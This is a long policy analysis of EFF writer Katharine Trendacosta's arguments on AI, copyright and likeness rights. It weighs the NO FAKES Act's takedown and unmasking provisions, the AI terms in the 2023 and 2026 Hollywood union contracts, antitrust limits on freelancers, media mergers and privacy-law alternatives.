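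The 2026 version of the bill lets the comedian contest this with a counter-notice. The office of Rep. Salazar, one of the bill's House sponsors, presents the counter-notice as a protection for free speech. To use it, the comedian must sign on paper in front of a notary, explain under penalty of perjury why the video is lawful, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The senator's staff receive a copy with the comedian's address and telephone number. The platform may then restore the video, but it doesn't have to, and it must wait at least 14 days, by which time the election is over.

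Anyone who sends a dishonest complaint is liable for $25,000 per false notice, or the victim's losses and legal costs if those are higher. EFF objected to the 2024 version because senders could escape the penalty by sincerely believing something unreasonable. The current text answers much of that objection by treating a failure to consider the exceptions in good faith as a knowing falsehood. Trendacosta still thinks the penalties are too weak to deter a malicious actor. A $25,000 penalty would worry most private individuals, but a studio or a Senate campaign could absorb it, and the comedian would have to sue to collect. The comedian also faces the same penalty for a false counter-notice.

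The platform's incentives are probably a greater danger to parody. A platform that leaves up an unlawful replica after a complaint risks at least $25,000, but the bill imposes no penalty for removing a lawful one. A platform that reasonably believed a video was not a replica would owe only actual damages, but one that reasonably believed the video was a lawful parody would get no such relief. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a tech industry group, told Roll Call (*AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026) that the bill creates "a dangerous financial incentive" to remove too much.

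#### Anonymity

The 2025 post's claim about unmasking is almost literally correct. A complainant could ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering a platform to identify a user, and the clerk would have to issue it, without a judge's review, if the paperwork was in order. The complainant would have to swear to the purpose of the request and attach the takedown notice, but would not have to prove that the replica is unlawful. Trendacosta and McSherry reported that people had abused a similar copyright procedure to unmask critics who merely quoted them.

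#### Tools and small companies

The objection about tools is weaker. Trendacosta and McSherry feared that the bill would let rightsholders veto innovation, since a bare allegation could force a tool offline. They were right that an allegation could make a host remove a tool, but the bill imposes liability only for tools designed or marketed to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people. A general image generator of the kind Trendacosta defended in 2023 would not be liable, though an add-on that trains it to reproduce one actor's face might be.

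They also argued that the cost of compliance would protect the tech giants from new competitors. The bill has no exemption for small sites that mainly host uploads. Each would have to register an agent with the Copyright Office within 90 days, and a site that failed to do so would face a presumption of bad faith and damages of up to $750,000 per work. Trendacosta and McSherry thought it "probably not a coincidence" that some of the giants accepted the bill. Rothman likewise thought the bill had grown to satisfy Google and other large companies. Google's YouTube already has a system for matching uploads. The industry is divided, though, since NetChoice opposes the bill.

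### The case for the bill

SAG-AFTRA, the union that represents actors and broadcasters, published an open letter supporting the bill with more than 16,000 signatures, according to Roll Call. This is awkward for Trendacosta, who argues that the bill would open a new way to exploit artists. The union has a reason to be confident, since its own agreements could replace the bill's limits on licences. But as Rothman pointed out, those agreements do little for performers outside the union, or for members who work for companies that have not signed its contracts.

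Studios and labels also support the bill. The law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman lists the Motion Picture Association, Disney and Getty Images among the supporters. The 2023 post had already singled out Getty. The labels' trade body, the RIAA, welcomed the bill's progress in MusicRow (2026), where supporters described it as protection for every American against exploitative voice and image clones. Their support is consistent with Trendacosta's suspicion that they expect to control the new right. But a label also loses money when a stranger releases a fake song in its singer's voice, so it shares the singer's interest in preventing such releases.

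The strongest case for such a right concerns people who are neither famous nor under contract. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), the sponsors' announcement from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, lists scammers and online predators who exploit people's voices and likenesses among the bill's targets. The teacher in the fake video could have it removed without hiring a lawyer or waiting for a judge, which could take months, and the site would have to block identical copies. In its post on the 2024 version, EFF accepted that deceptive replicas can do real harm, but said Congress should fill the gaps in existing law with narrower measures.

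#### The Take It Down Act

President Trump signed a narrower measure, the Take It Down Act, into law in May 2025. It covers sexual images published without the subject's consent, including deepfakes. The act makes publishing them a crime and requires social media companies to have a takedown process, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn'*, which described it when it was still a bill.

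Trendacosta and McSherry considered the Take It Down Act deeply flawed too, because it presses platforms to monitor what users post, even in encrypted form. They argued that Congress should at least see its effects before going further. That was sensible advice about takedown systems, since evidence of wrongful removals under one law would help Congress judge the other. The advice is less convincing for the harms themselves, because even if the Act works well against intimate images, it does nothing for a singer whose voice somebody has cloned or a doctor whose face appears in a fraudulent advert. They also did not say how long Congress should wait.

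#### Where the bill stands

The bill has appeared in four versions in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. Trendacosta's colleague Mullin (2026) reported in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that EFF had signed a letter urging the Senate Judiciary Committee not to go ahead with the latest version. The committee then approved it by voice vote on 18 June 2026. Four senators voiced reservations, mostly about free speech, including Ted Cruz, who had sponsored the Take It Down Act.

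On 30 September Cruz single-handedly blocked the bill on the Senate floor, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported. The bill could still pass as part of a larger package. In June Blackburn's spokesperson told Roll Call that Blackburn was negotiating one with the White House that would include NO FAKES and override some other AI laws. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

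### From training to likeness

Between 2023 and 2026, Trendacosta moved from criticizing a right over AI training to criticizing a right over likeness, and her emphasis shifted from artists' pay to censorship. The 2025 post is mostly about filters, takedowns and anonymity. Her 2021 post was already about filters and takedowns.

Trendacosta objects to a property right in a person's look and voice for one of the same reasons she objects to expanding copyright: companies can acquire such rights by contract. In 2025 she did little more than complain that NO FAKES would "consolidate control over the commercial exploitation of digital images". In 2026 the objection was again one of her main points, this time about studios and labels instead of Getty and the comics publishers.

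A likeness is not a copyrighted work, however, so her copyright argument applies to NO FAKES only by analogy. Her point about buyers' bargaining power applies almost unchanged, because a performer who needs the job will sign a replica licence as readily as a training clause. Her worry about takedowns also applies, because the bill's procedure resembles the one for copyright. The argument about the burden on small developers and hobbyists is weaker here, because someone who wants to clone an actor knows whom to ask, whereas a developer who needed permission for training might have to find millions of owners. A realistic fake of a living person can also deceive people, which an unlicensed picture in a training set does not do.

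## What would she use instead of copyright, and how well has it worked?

Trendacosta favours collective bargaining, in which a union negotiates pay and conditions for all the workers it represents, and she wants regulators to stop media companies from merging. She also treats deceptive replicas as a privacy problem, but the call for a privacy law comes mainly from her colleagues. In *AI and Copyright: Expanding Copyright Hurts Everyone* (February 2025), written for EFF, Tori Noble argued that laws aimed at labour rights, competition and privacy would do more about the harms of AI than wider copyright, and would also protect people from future technologies. Noble did not name a bill or propose any wording.

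### The screenwriters' bargain

In April 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for film and television writers, was renegotiating its main contract with the studios. In their post for EFF that month, Trendacosta and Doctorow presented the Guild's AI proposal as the right approach. Under the proposal, writers could use AI text for research, as they might use a Wikipedia article, but it could not count as source material for an adaptation or earn a writing credit. The Guild also held that nobody could own the copyright in AI text.

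A studio that filmed an AI-written script would therefore own no copyright in that script. Trendacosta and Doctorow called this "a major poison pill", because studios guard their rights jealously. A studio would have to either pay a writer at the start or lose control of the product later. Trendacosta and Doctorow thought the Guild misunderstood the technology, since it described AI output as a mosaic of the training data and overstated how often that output infringes. But the plan depends only on who gets paid and who owns the result, not on how a model works.

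Trendacosta's remedy depends on one of copyright's limits: the law protects only what a human created. *Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Double Bind*, a Harvard Law Review chapter on the writers' strike, warns that writers could become redundant if that rule were weakened. This gives her another reason to oppose expanding copyright. However, the rule deters studios less than it seems to. The same chapter notes that a person who reorganises AI-made material may get protection for the result, so a studio could pay somebody to rework an AI-written draft. The studio would also still own the copyright in what the director and crew contributed to the film.

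Trendacosta and Doctorow left out half of the Guild's proposal. The screenwriter John August, who sat on the Guild's negotiating committee, told the Copyright Office in May 2023 that the proposal would also forbid studios to train AI on scripts written under the Guild's contract. August (2023) explained in *AI and Copyright* that these writers do not own the copyright in their scripts, because they write them for hire. A training right based on copyright would therefore have gone to the studios. The Guild instead asked employers for a promise, which would not have restricted hobbyists or small developers, so it avoids Trendacosta's main objections to a training right. The studios refused to discuss AI, which was one of the reasons 11,500 writers went on strike that May.

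#### What the 2023 contract gave them

The contract that ended the strike was close to the half of the proposal that Trendacosta and Doctorow had praised. Suppose a studio gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay and asks her to fix it. Under the terms in WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the studio must tell her that software wrote it. The studio must also treat her as the first writer, so it can't use the AI draft to reduce her credit or pay her only a rewrite fee. She may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require her to.

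The final deal left out the ban on training. Fortune (2023) reported that the deal did not stop studios from training AI on scripts they owned. The Guild only reserved the right to argue that the contract or a law forbids such training.

#### The 2026 negotiations

Three years later the Guild asked for money. Before the talks, August conceded that "the companies own the copyrights", according to The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*. But he said writers already get a share when their employers make money by reusing their work, and that training should be no different.

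The demand stalled quickly. TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks* reported that the studios pointed to the collapse of Disney's deal with OpenAI as a sign that they had no serious business in licensing to AI companies. The Guild settled for written notice when a studio licenses scripts to train a commercial system, and the right to request a discussion, which may cover payment (WGA). Snow (2026) wrote in *Hollywood's AI war cools off* that the union fought for health care instead, because its health fund was roughly $200 million in the red. Members approved the contract with 90% in favour, and it runs until May 2030.

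SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, won more on AI. The union worried about "synthetics", AI-generated performers such as Tilly Norwood who are not copies of any real person. It was expected to demand that a production using one pay a compensation fund what a human actor would have earned, an idea nicknamed the "Tilly Tax". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the studios refused to consider it.

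Instead, the studios said they did not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brought "significant additional value". A producer must show that value over a digital replica of a real actor as well as over a human actor. Before using the synthetic performer, the producer must also notify the union and bargain with it. If they fail to agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than an actor would have been paid.

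Nobody defined "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argued that the uncertainty itself would deter producers. He expected each dispute to take about a month, which producers would have to fit into their shooting schedules. One or two lenient arbitration rulings could remove most of that deterrent.

Other terms are more concrete. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists these among them:

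- For films and shows that start shooting from July 2027, a producer needs an actor's consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica.
- A producer who uses a replica that the actor or someone else made must pay at least the daily minimum.
- During a strike, a producer cannot use a replica for work that needs the actor's consent and that the actor could refuse to do.

On training, the actors also got only notice and a discussion, and only for licences to unaffiliated companies. Their clause doesn't cover a studio that trains its own model, and apparently the writers' clause doesn't either. Trendacosta and Doctorow feared this case most in 2023. The actors approved their deal by a 91% vote on 19% turnout, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

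#### Jobs and enforcement

An AI clause helps only writers who get hired. TheWrap's *TV Writing Jobs Fell 42% in the Year After Hollywood Strikes* reported that television writing jobs fell by 1,319, or 42%, in the 2023–24 season, and that the Guild blamed cord-cutting, fewer streaming series and the studios' slowness to settle the strike. The Guild did not blame AI. It counted 37% fewer series that season (WGA (2025)). By June 2026, film and video employment in Los Angeles was 30% below its late-2022 peak, according to Snow.

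These figures can't show whether the AI terms saved any jobs, because there is no similar group of screenwriters who worked without them. But the slump probably helps explain the weak result on training in 2026. A union whose members are short of work and whose health fund is running out of money has little leverage to spare for a licensing market that barely exists.

Enforcement is also hard to judge. A writer may not be able to tell whether a person or a program wrote the draft she is given, so she depends on the studio's honesty. The Guild asks members to report any AI they encounter at work. In 2026 it decided that its 2023 rules needed few changes, which suggests that it had found no serious gap, though it was assessing its own contract.

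#### The Guild wants copyright too

The WGA, the union that Trendacosta and Doctorow chose as their model, disagrees with EFF about copyright. It backed Thomson Reuters against Ross in November 2025, and in October 2026 it joined two briefs supporting the New York Times against Microsoft and OpenAI.

This is a reasonable position for a union whose members don't own their scripts. If AI companies had to pay studios for training, the Guild could claim a share of the money, as it already does with reruns. Noble compares giving artists new copyrights to giving a bullied child more lunch money for the bully to take. The comparison fits screenwriters less well because their union can get some of the money back. Trendacosta and Doctorow did not discuss in 2023 whether a training right and collective bargaining could work together for screenwriters. So far, though, the Guild has not won a guaranteed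 share.

### Artists who have no union

The 2023 post's warnings were largely about freelancers. The Writers Guild's contract doesn't protect them, and they would find it hard to negotiate a similar one because US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices. Congress exempted unions, but courts have generally reserved that exemption for employees and treated freelancers as separate small businesses. If 500 freelance illustrators agreed to turn down an agency's commissions until it dropped an AI clause, the agency could sue them for an illegal boycott.

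Most novelists and many musicians also can't bargain collectively as employees. Screenwriters can because they give up their copyrights and work as employees, whereas novelists usually keep theirs. Collective bargaining, Trendacosta's preferred remedy, therefore misses many of the people who own work that AI companies might have to pay for. The book authors in the Anthropic settlement had no union contract to rely on and got their money by suing for copyright infringement.

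Voice actors, who the post says had to waive their rights at every session, are better placed because SAG-AFTRA has a video game contract with updated AI terms. The law may be becoming less strict for real freelancers. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Boston ruled that jockeys in Puerto Rico could refuse to race until they got better pay, even if they were independent contractors, because they were selling their labour. The Federal Trade Commission took a similar view of independent contractors in a January 2025 policy statement, but the statement doesn't bind the courts or prevent private companies from suing.

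Legislation would be more secure. The Protect Working Musicians Act, introduced in 2023, would have let small independent musicians bargain jointly with streaming services and AI developers, but it expired when that Congress ended. Doctorow, speaking for himself, has since urged artists to campaign for the right to bargain across a whole industry instead of for more copyright. That right would cover many more people than the Hollywood contracts do, but it would also need an act of Congress, so it is no easier to get than a new training right.

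### Keeping the studios apart

Bargaining is harder when there are fewer buyers. By December 2025, Warner Bros. Discovery had accepted a bid from Netflix, and Paramount Skydance had responded with a hostile one. Trendacosta wrote that the best outcome was for both bids to fail, and that "a functioning antitrust regime" would stop them.

Her reasons were mostly about viewers. Studios once made money by distributing a hit show widely, first through advertising and then by selling reruns to other channels. Now they compete for subscribers, so each wants to be the only place to watch what it owns. Buying a rival's catalogue is less risky than making new shows, which also requires "paying creative people to make them". Trendacosta expected mergers to bring higher prices, more adverts, worse apps and fewer chances to own a copy of anything. She saw one benefit for viewers in the subscription model,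 which was that Disney's ABC put the comedian Jimmy Kimmel back on air partly because Disney could not afford to lose subscribers just before a price rise.

The post mentions labour only in passing, and AI only in the form of a useless search summary, but it belongs with her argument about AI because both start from the buyer power of a few large companies. If concentration lets studios impose AI clauses, stopping mergers should at least keep the problem from growing.

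Regulators did not stop Paramount from buying Warner Bros. Discovery after Netflix lost the bidding war. In June 2026 the Justice Department found that the purchase was unlikely to harm competition (ABC News, *DOJ signs off on Paramount's acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery*, 2026). It did not require the companies to sell anything (Dina, *DOJ clears Paramount's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery without conditions*, 2026). The deal closed on 6 October after a legal fight with 12 state attorneys general (Manfredi, *Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery's $110 Billion Merger Closes*, 2026). The merged company is called Skydance (ABC News, *Paramount and Warner Bros are now one Hollywood giant*, 2026).

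Trendacosta had predicted this, writing that the federal government had little incentive to stop Hollywood's giants from growing. Her remedy has therefore gone untried more than it has failed, but it relied on enforcers she did not expect to act. Even blocking the merger would only have preserved a market she already considered too concentrated. In December 2024, the Writers Guild wrote to the chief executives of seven studios about AI training. Two of those studios have since merged. The union's minimum terms still apply to the merged company, but writers who earn more than the minimum have one fewer bidder for their work.

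Noble's *Copyright Kills Competition* (February 2026) differs in emphasis, presenting copyright itself as a cause of market concentration. One of her examples is a US law against breaking digital locks. Manufacturers have used the law to block rival printer cartridges and garage door openers. Another example is music streaming. The big record labels received a combined 18% stake in Spotify, and Google reportedly paid more than $400 million to a single label, but Noble says artists rarely received much of this money. She gives no figures for the artists' share, so the example is stronger support for her claim about who negotiates than for her claim about who ends up with the money.

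### What a privacy law could do

In 2023 Trendacosta and Doctorow raised two privacy problems. A model with few training pictures of a medical condition might reproduce a recognisable patient, and people can use AI to make deceptive images that shame or defame someone. Trendacosta and Doctorow did not propose a statute. They wanted each use of deceptive images judged on its merits, because a fake picture of a politician burning the Constitution may be fair comment if nobody passes it off as real.

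In *Privacy First* (2023), its fuller proposal, EFF asks Congress to pass a general law on personal data. Companies would need people's consent to use their data for anything beyond what a service requires, and individuals could sue companies that broke the rules. Such a law could stop a photo app from training a model on its customers' private pictures without asking them. It might also cover a company that builds replicas from people's faces or voices. It would be less useful against an anonymous user who posts a fake of an ex-partner or a teacher, because data laws mainly govern what companies collect. This is part of why Congress turned to the Take It Down Act and is considering NO FAKES, both of which EFF has criticised.

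A privacy law would be harder to apply to pictures on the open web. Many of the people in Stable Diffusion's training images presumably never knew they were there. If the law required consent from everyone with a recognisable face, developers would have to find millions of people. EFF makes the same objection to copyright licensing. EFF also defends automated copying of public pages. Noble's *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF* (June 2026) opposed technical standards that would help websites turn away crawlers, because researchers and archivists also depend on crawlers. A law could avoid some of this conflict by restricting particular uses of the pictures, such as extracting measurements of a face, without restricting copying.

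Actors have already won a little of this protection through their union. Under the 2026 contract, producers may use performers' fingerprints, palm prints or iris scans only for security or purposes related to the film, and must restrict access to digital replicas.

No privacy law would help with the complaint that started the argument. An agency that replaces 15 of an illustrator's commissions with AI pictures has not invaded her privacy, because neither her painting of a dragon nor her style contains personal data.
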